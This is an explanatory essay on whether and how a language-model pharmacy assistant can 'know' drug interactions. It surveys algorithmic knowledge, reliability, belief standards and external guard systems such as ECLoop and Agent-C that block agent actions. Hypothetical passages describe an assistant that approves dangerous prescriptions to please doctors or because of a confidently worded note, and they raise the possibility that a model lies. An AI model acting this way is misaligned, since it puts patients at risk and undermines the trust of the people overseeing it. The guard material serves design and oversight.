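| Model's answer to "Do these two drugs interact?" | Output for "they interact" | Output for "they do not interact" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | "Yes" | "No" |
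| "No" | "No" | "Yes" |
| "I don't know" | "?" | "?" |

Each "No" in the table is correct if the "Yes" in the same row is correct, because an agent that knows the drugs interact cannot also know that they do not. If the designer had good reason to trust the model's reports of ignorance, "I don't know" could become "No" in both columns. Either way, the assistant lacks X and must refer the prescription.

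Halpern and Pucella define two ways for an algorithm to handle negation automatically. The weak version swaps "Yes" and "No" and leaves "?" alone, as the table does. The strong version answers "Yes" to "not p" whenever it does not answer "Yes" to p. The strong version would be dangerous in the pharmacy, because an assistant that answered "I don't know" when asked whether the drugs interact would count as knowing that they do not, and could approve the prescription. Soysal's *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* (2023) uses a convention that suits language models better, in which "No" is a negative answer and "?" means "I don't know".

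### What soundness asks of a query

We can show that a query procedure is sound without first working out K. Suppose the procedure depends only on the agent's local state and never returns "Yes" to p at a point of the system where p is false. If it returns "Yes" at one point, it also returns "Yes" at every other point with the same local state, so p is true at all of them, which is the definition of K p. Every "Yes" is therefore justified. If the procedure returns "?" in all other cases, it never returns "No", so it is sound.

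Soundness is difficult to establish because it must hold at "any point of the system". If the assistant answers correctly about all 1,000 drug pairs in a benchmark, those answers still all come from the actual world and its medical literature. For each pair that the assistant correctly calls safe, soundness also depends on what it would have answered if the pair had been dangerous and the literature had reported it as safe. The benchmark contains no such case. No number of correct answers can therefore establish soundness, although a single wrong "Yes" would refute it, since the actual world is one of the runs.

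Benchmarks are still useful. The dangerous pairs in the test show what the assistant does when "the drugs do not interact" is false, and a designer can treat them as stand-ins for the ways the next pair might be dangerous. This assumes that the next pair resembles those in the test, and even then it gives an error rate rather than a guarantee.

### Random answers as evidence

Language models also often pick their answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute, so the same question can get "Yes" once and "No" the next time. X p then has no definite truth value. Halpern and Pucella solve this by treating the random choices as an additional input, like a recorded series of coin tosses. Once the series is fixed, X p is either true or false, and its probability is the total probability of all the series that lead to "Yes".

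In their account, a "Yes" from an algorithm that can be wrong is evidence for p. They measure its weight by comparing how often the algorithm returns "Yes" when p is true and when p is false:

w = P("Yes" | p) / [P("Yes" | p) + P("Yes" | not p)].

For example, Bob wants to know whether a coin is fair or has two heads. He tosses it once and takes heads as a "Yes" to "two heads". A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does half the time, so the weight is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 2/3.

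This weight is not the probability that p is true, which also depends on how probable p was beforehand:

P(p | "Yes") = w × prior / [w × prior + (1 − w) × (1 − prior)].

Suppose the assistant returns "Yes" with probability 0.9 if p is true and 0.2 if p is false. The weight is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. With a prior of 0.5, the probability of p after a "Yes" is also about 82%, but with a prior of 0.1 it is only 33%. If one drug pair in ten interacts, and p is "these drugs interact", two out of three warnings will be false alarms. If p is "these drugs do not interact", the prior is 0.9 and a "Yes" raises the probability to about 97.6%, still below the 99% standard from the earlier example.

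Often nobody can name a prior. Halpern and Pucella suggest asking what prior one would have to accept in order to act. If an algorithm returns "Yes" with probability 0.999 when p is true and 0.001 when it is false, a prior of 1% is enough for a "Yes" to raise the probability of p to 90%. With the assistant's 0.9 and 0.2, the hospital would have to be about 96% sure of p before asking for a "Yes" to bring it to 99%.

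Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm (α, β)-reliable for p if it returns "Yes" with probability at least α wherever p is true, and at most β wherever p is false. A "Yes" then has a weight of at least α/(α + β), provided the agent's information does not already rule p out. These bounds again apply to every state in the model, so β is a worst-case bound. In one of their examples, a robot uses an imprecise sensor to judge whether a wall is at most 10 units away. The robot wrongly returns "Yes" a quarter of the time if the wall is at 11, and never if it is at 12 or beyond. β is therefore 1/4, no matter how rarely the wall is at 11.

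A benchmark average can hide this kind of variation. The assistant's error rate of 0.2 on dangerous pairs might combine a rate of 0.05 on well-documented pairs with 0.65 on obscure ones, if a quarter of the dangerous pairs are obscure. If α and the prior are both 0.9 in each group, a pair that gets the answer "Yes, they are compatible" has a 99.4% probability of being safe if it is well-documented and about 92.6% if it is obscure. A hospital with a 99% standard could accept the answer for the well-documented pair and should refer the obscure one to the pharmacist. To do so, it would need a separate error rate for each group and a way to tell which group a new pair belongs to.

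### Asking the same model again

Bob can make his chance of error as small as he likes by tossing the coin more times, because a fair coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up heads ten times in a row. Halpern and Pucella's example of a test for prime numbers works similarly. If a number is not prime, at least half of the test's possible random choices will show this, so each repetition is another chance to detect it.

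Asking a language model again repeats only the random choice of an answer, because the parameters and the text that shaped them stay the same. The assistant could have a false "Yes" rate of 0.2 in two extreme ways. It might call every dangerous pair safe one time in five, in which case ten false answers in a row would occur about once in ten million tries. Or it might always call one-fifth of the dangerous pairs safe and never make that mistake with the rest. In the second case, ten identical answers provide no more evidence than one. If a model has learned from a false report that a pair is safe, its errors will probably be of the second kind.

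Real models make such errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in substance, in all 15 further samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. On science questions with four options, wrong answers would coincide a third of the time if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they coincided 65% of the time, and 77% when the same model reasoned before answering. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, although it also made them rarer.

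*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) suggests modelling this as a correlation between calls that reduces the benefit of a majority vote. By a standard formula from survey statistics, 15 answers with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent ones. The hospital would probably learn more from a second source whose errors have different causes.

### Easy computation and the capacity to act

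Soysal keeps the idea that knowledge depends on an agent's algorithms, but ties it more closely to action. On her account, an agent knows p if she can easily and correctly compute that p is true, and so can make her actions depend on whether p is true. Soysal finds the original version of the idea too permissive about time, since it allows an agent to have this kind of knowledge of a statement that takes weeks to work out. Someone who needs three weeks to determine that 38,629 is prime does not yet know it. She does know that 38,624 is not prime, even if the question has never come up, because she can see the answer at once.

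Soysal therefore sets a time limit, which may vary with the context. For the pharmacy, a natural limit is the time the assistant has before it must respond. An assistant that can combine the two leaflets in a few seconds then knows that the drugs interact, but one that would need an hour does not. Halpern and colleagues partly account for time by requiring the algorithm to finish within one step of a run and spreading longer computations over several local states. This suits models that write out their reasoning, because the text becomes part of the input record. The assistant may lack X when the prescription arrives and have it after writing a page of reasoning. A rule should therefore specify how much reasoning the assistant must do before the test applies.

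Soysal's minimum requirement for correctness is that the answer be true in the actual situation. This is much weaker than soundness, and benchmark accuracy does bear on it. On its own it would count lucky guesses as knowledge, but Soysal notes that one can add conditions such as safety, which requires the algorithm to be right in all nearby possible worlds where the agent uses it. Safety seems to handle misleading training text better than K does. For a widely prescribed pair, the literature could have been wrong only if a great many people had made the same mistake, so a world where that happened is not nearby. For a pair known from one case report, a single careless author would be enough. The designer still has to make a judgment, but about which worlds are nearby instead of which are possible.

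Soysal also considers X too focused on language. A chess player may find the right move without being able to explain it, and a baseball outfielder may run to the right spot without being able to say where the ball will land. She therefore allows "Yes" to stand for any behaviour that would tend to serve the agent's aims if p were true. This is sensible for people but awkward for a specification. If approving the prescription itself counts as a "Yes" to "the drugs do not interact", the assistant gives that answer whenever it approves, and the rule reduces to "approve only if the drugs do not interact". For the word "know" to add anything to the rule, the designer needs a query that is separate from the action it controls.

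The most basic objection to this view is that X, without constraints, is just output. A program that answers "Yes" to every query has X of every statement and of its negation. Halpern and colleagues accept this, and say that unconstrained X has no interesting properties of its own. They propose requiring soundness, but this is unattainable for facts like (b) if the designer counts misleading literature as possible. Reliability is easier to achieve, but it applies to one statement at a time and does not require answers to different questions to cohere.

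Soysal proposes constraints on how an agent's answers must fit together. For example, an agent who would answer "Yes" to "A and B" must also answer "Yes" to A and to B, and an agent who answers "Yes" to A must answer "No" to "not A". She does not require agents to know every simple consequence of what they know, because over a long enough chain of simple steps that would make them logically omniscient. An agent meets most of the constraints if it would eventually give the required answer.

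A designer can check such constraints by asking questions, but the constraints apply only to the answers. An assistant could answer every question about drug interactions correctly and consistently, and still approve prescriptions according to how confidently the doctor worded the request. This cannot happen in an ordinary algorithmic program, which runs the query and approves or refers the prescription according to the result. If the hospital leaves the decision to the assistant, nothing in the definition of X connects the assistant's answer to what it does next.

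## The view that knowledge requires belief-like internal states

On the third view, belief should connect an agent's answers to its actions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) describes belief as the attitude of regarding something as true, and says that someone who believes a claim typically tends to act as if it were true. Suppose a pharmacist wrote in every exam that two drugs interact, and then dispensed them together without hesitation. Her colleagues would wonder whether she believed her own answers. Most philosophers agree that knowing something involves believing it, so if the pharmacy assistant has nothing like beliefs, it knows nothing, however many questions it answers correctly.

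The argument can also run in reverse. A language model can tell people that Paris is the capital of France, so it is natural to say that it knows this, and if it knows this, it must believe it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) calls this the easiest way to argue that models have beliefs, but takes the question further. A belief is a particular kind of internal state, and carrying information, or even representing a fact, is not enough to have one. A doctor who supposes for the sake of argument that two drugs interact represents them as interacting, but she is not mistaken if they turn out to be safe, as she would be if she believed it.

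The third view handles misleading training text better than K does. In the fifth run with the football sentence, the assistant counted under K as knowing that the drugs interact, although it was trained on text stating that they are safe. On the third view, if the assistant believes anything about the two drugs, it falsely believes that they are safe, so it does not know that they interact.

### Five definitions of knowledge

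Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and adapted them to language models. For fact (b), that the two drugs do not interact, they come to roughly this:

- Knowledge is true belief. The drugs do not interact, and the assistant believes this in a way that fits with its other beliefs.
- Knowledge is justified true belief. The assistant must also have good grounds for the belief.
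- Knowledge is a mental state in its own right, which nobody can break down into belief plus something else. The assistant must be in that state.
- Knowledge is true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as care with evidence.
- Knowledge is what makes correct predictions possible. For this definition, Fierro and colleagues use a threshold of 0.95.

The definitions can give different results for the same case. Suppose the assistant assumes that any pair of drugs is safe if its training text contained no warning, and is right about a particular pair. It then has a true belief, but whether the belief is justified depends on how often dangerous pairs go unreported. With the invented figures used earlier, a pair with no published warning has a 90% chance of being safe, which many people would consider poor grounds for handing out the drugs.

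Even the first definition, true belief, requires more than affirming a fact. When Fierro and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model, it affirmed both a fact about the platypus and a statement that contradicts that fact. A query procedure that asked only about the fact would return "Yes". Under the true-belief definition, however, the model does not know the fact, because it does not hold the fact as part of a consistent set of beliefs.

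These definitions are also hard to put into a specification. In the four-point example, the assistant has the same local state at points 1 and 2. If it believes at both that the drugs do not interact, its belief is true at point 1 and false at point 2, so it has knowledge only at point 1. No test on the assistant's own state can distinguish the two points, so no ordinary program can exactly implement a rule that depends on this knowledge. K avoids this problem by counting the assistant as ignorant at both points. A designer who prefers the third view would have to write "approve only if you *believe* that the drugs do not interact", and find out separately how often such beliefs are true.

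Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not know things and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. In each group, 35% gave neither answer. The survey is undated, but the paper came out in October 2024, so the respondents were judging models that are now at least two years old. There seems to be no later survey of both professions on this question.

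### Four standards for belief

A rule that depends on what the assistant believes requires an account of what counts as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note that the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't carry over to models. A researcher can offer a person a dollar if two drugs interact or a dollar if they do not, and see which bet she takes. A model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care about it. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which they cannot do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false (or likely to some degree) and that the model uses to produce its output. Such a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards.

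The first requirement is accuracy. Readings of the internal state should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. For the assistant, these would be questions about pairs of drugs that every textbook covers. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text, which would be fairer to a model with bad sources, but reasonableness is much harder to test. They also point out that accuracy alone is weak evidence, because other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of questions. For example, a state that tracks whether two drug names often occur near the word "warning" would look accurate on the textbook pairs but would be useless for a pair with a single case report.

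Coherence requires the state to assign the same truth value to "drug A interacts with drug B" and "drug B interacts with drug A", and the opposite value to "A and B do not interact". It must also cover combinations, such as "A interacts with B but not with C". If the state comes in degrees, the degrees should roughly obey the laws of probability. A tester can check all this without knowing any pharmacology, just as one can check that a model does not class both "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" as false. But a state that tracks whether most doctors think the drugs interact can be about as coherent as one that tracks whether they do interact, so coherence does not identify belief either.

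Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state works across subjects. A reading calibrated on heart drugs should also work on antibiotics, and preferably on allergies and doses. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard partly serves the observer. A model that tracked the truth differently in each subject could still have beliefs in some sense, but a hospital could not rely on readings in subjects where it had not checked the method.

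The last standard is use, which X lacks. The model must tend to rely on the state when deciding what to do, as a person relies on a belief. The natural way to test this is to change the state from "safe" to "interacts", leave everything else alone, and see whether the assistant refers a prescription it would have approved. If it still approves the prescription, the result is harder to interpret, because an agent's actions also depend on its goals. An assistant that has learned mainly to please doctors might approve a prescription even when its internal state correctly marks the drugs as dangerous.

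Herrmann and Levinstein judge that the methods available in 2024 fell short of these standards, partly because probes that seemed to detect truth failed on negated sentences. They allow that models may have no state that meets the standards, and think that talk of belief would then not be very useful.

### Representation and belief

Later work has mostly separated two questions, whether models represent the world and whether any of those representations are beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, answer yes to the first. They find that language models meet the conditions that leading theories set for representation, including that an internal state carry information about the world and affect behaviour. They leave the second question open, because a belief must also play a steady part in producing action.

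Their greatest worry is instability. A small change in wording can change what a model does, which makes it hard to say what the model believed in the first place. They offer two possible explanations: each session may be a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the beliefs may be stable and the model sometimes lies. Neither would reassure a hospital much. If the first is right, testing the assistant on Monday shows little about the beliefs of the session that handles Tuesday's prescriptions, except to the extent that shared parameters make the sessions alike. If the second is right, the assistant's answers are unreliable as a query procedure.

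Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, stress that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. A common example is a frog whose nerve cells fire at flies and occasionally at bees. Either the frog mistakes the bee for a fly, or its cells correctly detect "fly or bee". On most theories, the answer depends on what evolution or learning selected the cells to detect. Suppose the assistant has a state that responds both to dangerous drug pairs and to harmless pairs that newspapers once raised a scare about. If training selected this state for tracking danger, it is wrong about the harmless pairs. If training selected it for tracking what people write, it is right about both, but then the assistant has no belief about danger. Training a network to predict text seems to favour the second reading. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo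 and Millière that later training on human preferences can favour the first if it selects for factual accuracy. If that is correct, whether the assistant has beliefs about drugs depends partly on what its developers rewarded.

Others reject the ascription altogether. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If so, the assistant's statement "these drugs interact" would express no belief. This is a problem for any attempt to learn what the assistant believes by asking it, but less of a problem for the search for internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a person who recites French sentences by sound alone may say nothing meaningful and still have many beliefs.

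*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the position of Goddu and colleagues, who think that models lack a grounded grasp of truth. They think that crediting models with even part of human knowledge is "misguided and downright dangerous", because it leads people to misjudge the technology's limits. The overview also describes the milder position of Yildirim and Paul, who grant models "instrumental knowledge", or statistical connections that support useful predictions. This resembles the last of the five definitions. It might be all the hospital needs for common drugs, but it gives no reason to expect good answers about rare ones.

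The philosopher Grace Helton argues that nobody believes a thing unless they are able to give it up in the face of strong evidence. Her work suggests an objection to treating knowledge in parameters as belief. The assistant's parameters no longer change, so what they store about the two drugs will stay the same whatever the evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's activations do respond to evidence. If the input record contains a new safety bulletin about the pair, the model can take it into account for the rest of the session. They suggest that Helton's argument allows models to have occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, while what the parameters store would not count as belief. On this reading, the assistant does not believe fact (b) while it is idle, but may come to believe it when a prescription arrives. That would be enough for the pharmacy rule, which applies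 only when a prescription is waiting.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The best reply to these doubts is that belief does not require a particular inner mechanism. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold, roughly, that a system has the beliefs an observer would need to ascribe to it to make good sense of its behavior. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in the ways characteristic of someone who believes it. Schwitzgebel compares belief to a personality trait in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being outgoing, so a creature with a quite different internal makeup could be one too.

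Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience among the relevant dispositions, so he would class a system without it as an in-between case at best. For artificial systems he suggests the term "belief*", which does not require consciousness. A model might believe* that the drugs interact if it consistently said so when asked and often produced text in line with that fact when it mattered to another question, such as which painkiller to suggest instead. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly speaks of "quasi-beliefs".

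Supporters of this reply disagree about how far it extends. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that all viable interpretationist theories, and all viable dispositionalist theories of the narrower sort, imply that language agents have beliefs. It also mentions the worry that some versions would attribute beliefs to a thermometer, which added background conditions can prevent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) holds that ordinary practice provides a reason to ascribe knowledge and belief to models, though other evidence can defeat it, and recommends more caution about consciousness. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) finds it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare model but misleading to speak of its beliefs, because a bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. The word "belief" becomes more fitting as the system does more,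 and the assistant can at least approve and refer.

If predictive success justifies ascribing beliefs to a model, researchers can measure how well those beliefs predict its behavior. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment will score higher. They gave each model 16 prompts per case, of which three asked how probable something was and 13 asked for a decision. They used some of the responses to infer a single number between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other responses.

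This worked well for the most capable models. Predictions based on the one number ordered the withheld responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted their statistical model on two areas and tested it on the third. Weaker models were much less predictable. These results are evidence against the idea that instability rules out belief in language models generally, and the instability that troubled earlier writers may be partly due to the models they had.

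When two of the models reasoned before giving a probability, roughly half of the variation in their answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning they happened to produce. So the belief belongs partly to the parameters and partly to the session. A model that was consistently wrong about kidney disease could score just as well, because the scores measure predictability rather than accuracy. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything. This hardly matters to the hospital, which wants to predict what the assistant will do with a prescription.

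A more practical difficulty is that the behavioural accounts, like Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, make action part of belief. Suppose the assistant has a duty to warn the doctor if it knows that the drugs interact. An assistant that answers correctly when asked but once fails to warn the doctor has broken the rule. If the interaction never affects what the assistant does, the case for saying that it believes the drugs interact is weaker, and so is the case for saying that it has broken the rule. An assistant that always ignored the interaction would therefore be harder to fault than one that ignored it once. A specification can prevent this by defining belief through behaviour other than the act it governs, such as the assistant's answers and the alternatives it suggests.

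### Partial belief and a rule that needs a yes or a no

A belief, like a personality trait, can be partly present. Suppose the assistant says that two drugs interact whenever someone asks, and usually mentions the interaction in its summaries, but treats the pair as safe if the doctor's note is confidently worded. Schwitzgebel would regard this as an in-between case in which no further fact about the assistant would settle whether it "really" believes the drugs interact, but the software still has to approve the prescription or refer it.

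A designer can settle such cases by considering each rule's purpose. The prohibition is meant to prevent dangerous approvals, so the assistant should treat a half-present belief that the drugs are safe as no belief and refer the prescription. The duty is meant to get warnings to doctors, so the assistant should treat a half-present belief that the drugs interact as a belief and send the warning. The two decisions do not conflict, but they lead to unnecessary referrals and false alarms. The hospital also needs a way to detect half-present beliefs, which would mean asking the question in several forms and contexts before each decision.

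Alternatively, the specification could name a degree of belief, meaning either how confident the assistant is or how fully it has the belief. Confidence at least has a scale, so a rule could read "refer the prescription if the probability of an interaction is above 1%". Smolin and Wilder tested instructions of this type with thresholds between 5% and 33%, and the strongest of the three models examined in detail came closest to following them. This result may not hold at 1%. Millière and Buckner also report an argument by Keeling and Street that all the main ways of measuring a model's confidence are unreliable. For instance, stated confidence varies with the random choice of words, and agreement between repeated answers depends on settings that the user controls.

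There is no scale for measuring how fully an agent has a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein say that each of their standards is a matter of degree, but they propose no way of weighing accuracy against coherence, and it is hard to see where one would come from. The hospital could set a separate minimum for each standard, such as the same verdict on 99 out of 100 rephrasings. It would then be regulating test results and using "belief" to mean passing the tests.

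Limiting the rule to a named domain looks more promising, but to test the assistant on that domain, the hospital would have to compile a drug interaction table. The rule could count the assistant's belief only for pairs of drugs on a published list and require a referral for everything else. This resembles the way Halpern and colleagues define completeness for a limited set of statements, and an ordinary program can check whether a pair is on the list. The hospital would choose pairs on which the assistant's answers, summaries and decisions had proved accurate and steady. Unless uniformity holds, success with heart drugs would not justify adding antibiotics, so the hospital would have to test each group, or even each pair, separately. Each test requires a correct answer from another source, and the correct answers for all the listed pairs would make up the interaction table.

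## The view that specifications should govern an external record

On the fourth view, the language model only proposes actions. A record outside the model lists the facts established so far, and an ordinary program, called a guard, permits an action only if the record contains the facts that the action requires. For example, a hospital that has compiled an interaction table to test the assistant's beliefs could instead have a guard consult the table before each approval. The assistant's beliefs would then no longer matter for this rule.

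Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, worry about agents that act on knowledge they do not have. They propose that an agent may act on a belief only if the belief follows from its observable history, such as the conversation, its stored notes and the outputs of its tools. In their example, a shop's agent proposes a refund of $127, but a guard blocks it because the record shows that the customer has not returned the item. They add that researchers have explored rules about knowledge and belief less than rules about permissions, budgets or the order of actions.

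A record also lets the designer replace a knowledge condition with one that can be tested, because the guard only has to check whether the record contains the right entry. The designer had no such test when fact (b), that the two drugs do not interact, was stored in the parameters.

### Agents that exchange secrets

In the most detailed proposal of this kind, *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) recommend that models read the current state of their environment from structured memory instead of relying on their own. They argue that most systems made of several language models ignore decades of research on multi-agent systems. Developers train each model alone, to answer users, and then use scripts to pass text between the models. The models tend to pool all their information, without separating what they know from what they know about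 other agents' knowledge. If one model checked allergies and another checked interactions, the second might assume that the first had seen a warning that only the second had received. Much of the evidence for this weakness comes from tests in 2023 and 2024, so newer models may do better, but the recommendation doesn't depend on whether they do.

Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, take up this complaint. Their design has a policy model, which is a language model that proposes actions, a symbolic state that records exactly which agent has which information, and a guard. A separate store holds uncertain beliefs, and an archive holds past messages and documents. The policy model may use both as context, but neither can satisfy a knowledge condition. A decision proceeds as follows:

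1. The system observes the task and the state of the agents.
2. It retrieves relevant events, messages and rules from the archive.
3. It combines these with a summary of the symbolic state in a prompt of limited length.
4. The policy model proposes an action in a fixed format, which includes the type of action, the agents involved and the evidence for it.
5. The guard checks the action against the exact symbolic state, the protocol and the budget.
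6. If a condition fails, the guard refuses the action and reports which condition it was. Otherwise, the system prepares the change without yet doing anything in the outside world.
7. The system records the action and updates the symbolic state, and only then carries out any external effect.

Two optional steps use the guard's verdicts and later outcomes to train the policy model to propose better actions. Because the guard reads the exact state, an error in the summary can lead the model to propose a bad action but cannot lead the guard to permit it. A human reviewer may authorise a different action or change a rule, but neither makes a failed condition true. In the pharmacy, "approved by the pharmacist" would be a separate type of action with its own conditions.

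The worked example has three agents, a, b and c, who each start with one secret. When two agents call each other, they exchange all the secrets they have. The policy model proposes a call between a and b, on the condition that a does not yet know b's secret. The guard checks this condition against the symbolic state, without querying the model, and permits the call because the condition holds. The state is then updated to record that a and b each know both secrets. If the model proposes the same call again under the same condition, the guard refuses it because a already knows b's secret. The call history stays unchanged, and the model receives a label for the condition that failed.

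The symbolic state must record what each agent received in each call, as well as who called whom, because an agent's knowledge depends on what it received. For example, if a calls c at the start, a learns only c's secret. If c has already spoken to b, a also learns b's secret and can infer that c got it from an earlier call.

Knowledge here is K, defined over call histories instead of runs. Nasiri and colleagues also give each history a weight, so agents can consider some more likely than others, and they equate knowledge with probability one. They prove that changing the weights never changes the guard's decision on a knowledge condition, as long as no weight drops to zero. If a has just called b and is 99.9% confident that c has since called b too, the condition "a knows that c has b's secret" still fails, because c may have called nobody.

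They also prove that, for a restricted language, a program can always determine whether the guard should permit a call. The difficulty is that the other agents may have called each other any number of times, so there are infinitely many possible histories to consider. The proof translates the guard's conditions into a logic for which Apt and Wojtczak had already shown that such questions are decidable. A condition may state that a has b's secret, or that a knows that b has c's secret, and may combine such statements using "and" and "not". It may not nest knowledge, as in "a knows that b knows that c has d's secret". The result also doesn't cover probability thresholds, common knowledge or ordinary tool calls, and it gives no upper bound on how long the check may take.

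The restricted language is still useful for coordination. Barke and Murali suggest that two agents should not commit to a plan unless each knows the plan and knows that the other knows it. The language can express this rule if one treats the plan as a secret.

The paper does not report an implementation. Nasiri and colleagues describe the effects of the learned components as hypotheses and say limited experiments are under way. They have defined what happens when an agent makes a call, but not yet what happens when it sends a message or makes an announcement. A hospital could copy the division of labour, but the proofs do not cover charts or drug tables.

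### Evidence before an edit

Coding agents provide some experimental evidence for the approach. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that change a program before examining enough of it. For example, an agent may rewrite a function without looking at the functions that call it.

The ECLoop system first has a language model read the bug report and the structure of the code and list what the agent should observe before each kind of change. The list might require the agent to inspect a function's callers before editing the function, reproduce the failure before attempting a fix, or check the available tests before submitting the result. ECLoop links each condition to particular pieces of code and discards any it cannot link. An ordinary program then checks the log of commands and outputs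 to see which conditions the agent has met. The agent may read files and run searches freely, but ECLoop blocks an edit or submission until the relevant conditions are met, and reports what is missing.

The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with hidden tests that determine whether a repair works. Xu and colleagues ran two models, each inside two agent programs:

| Agent program | Model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Change in tokens used |
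|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | −12.1% |
| mini-swe-agent | MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | −6.2% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | −5.4% |
| Codex CLI | MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | −1.4% |

The agents used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) even though they had to investigate more, presumably because they spent less effort on bad repairs. The stronger model gained less, and both are well behind the best models of late 2026, which might gain even less.

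In a further test on 100 problems, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system. It solved 58 when ECLoop listed the missing evidence but did not hold anything back, and also 58 when a summary in ordinary prose replaced the structured conditions.

ECLoop is less strict than the pharmacy rule. After holding back the same change three times, it lets the change through and records which conditions remain unmet. That is tolerable for a repair that someone will test later, but the pharmacy would need to refer the prescription instead. The hospital would write the pharmacy's conditions, but in ECLoop the model that does the work also writes the conditions, so it may leave out the very thing it would have overlooked.

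### Rules about the order of actions

Most guards enforce rules that do not mention knowledge or evidence. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. One rule for a shop requires the agent to look up the customer's identity before it opens an order. The lookup must have succeeded, the order must exist, and it must belong to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules and the history of calls into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether the next call would break a rule. If it would, the model has to generate another call.

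This rule has nearly the same effect as "open the order only if you know that it belongs to this customer", but it replaces the knowledge condition with a successful lookup and an ownership check. Agent-C can also query the shop's database for facts that the agent has never seen. For example, when the agent proposes a refund, the guard can check whether the payment method matches the one used for the purchase. ECLoop's conditions, by contrast, concern what the agent has observed. An Agent-C rule for the pharmacy could check the interaction table directly, whether or not the assistant had looked at it, so the prohibition would no longer include the word "know".

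In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, every agent with Agent-C complied with the rules in every case. The guard ensures this by blocking any call that would break a rule, so the task completion rate is more informative. On ordinary shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80% with the guard and 77% without it, while the smaller Qwen3-32B completed 53% with it and 26% without it. These figures count a run that broke a rule as a failure, which partly explains the improvement. For Qwen3-32B, the guard increased the average time per task by 44%.

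Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions. Agent-C lets a developer require an agent to close a file at some point after opening it. If the agent tries to finish without closing it, Agent-C can end the session in an error state, but it cannot make the agent do so. Similarly, a pharmacy guard cannot make the assistant warn the doctor. The program that reads the interaction table could send the warning instead, but then the model would have no part in fulfilling the duty.

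### Errors and gaps in the record

A guard enforces what its record contains, even when the record is wrong. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured the effect of such errors in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* Their agents worked through simulated purchasing projects in which a user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned others that were already finished. A project succeeded only if the agent completed every required step correctly and took no wrong ones. With a guard that tracked which steps were done, blocked or cancelled, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 98% of projects. When Zhang and colleagues introduced random errors into the guard's record, success fell to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per project, 41% with 1.9, and 6% with 6.5.

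Errors can also arise when software translates ordinary language into entries. In the same study, a language model matched each request to a step of the project. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the requests, the first model still matched about 97.6% of them correctly, but the guarded agent's success fell from 100% to 78% because a single mistake could ruin a whole project. The pharmacy faces a similar problem if the doctor writes a brand name that the software matches to the wrong drug. The guard would then approve the prescription based on a correct entry for a different pair.

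Entries also go out of date. Barke and Murali give the example of an assistant that checks someone's calendar early in a conversation and books a meeting much later, when the person may no longer be free. Similarly, if a patient mentions a reaction to penicillin after the software has copied the chart, the entry "no allergy" is out of date. The record needs to show when and where each fact was obtained, and the guard needs a rule about how old an entry may be.

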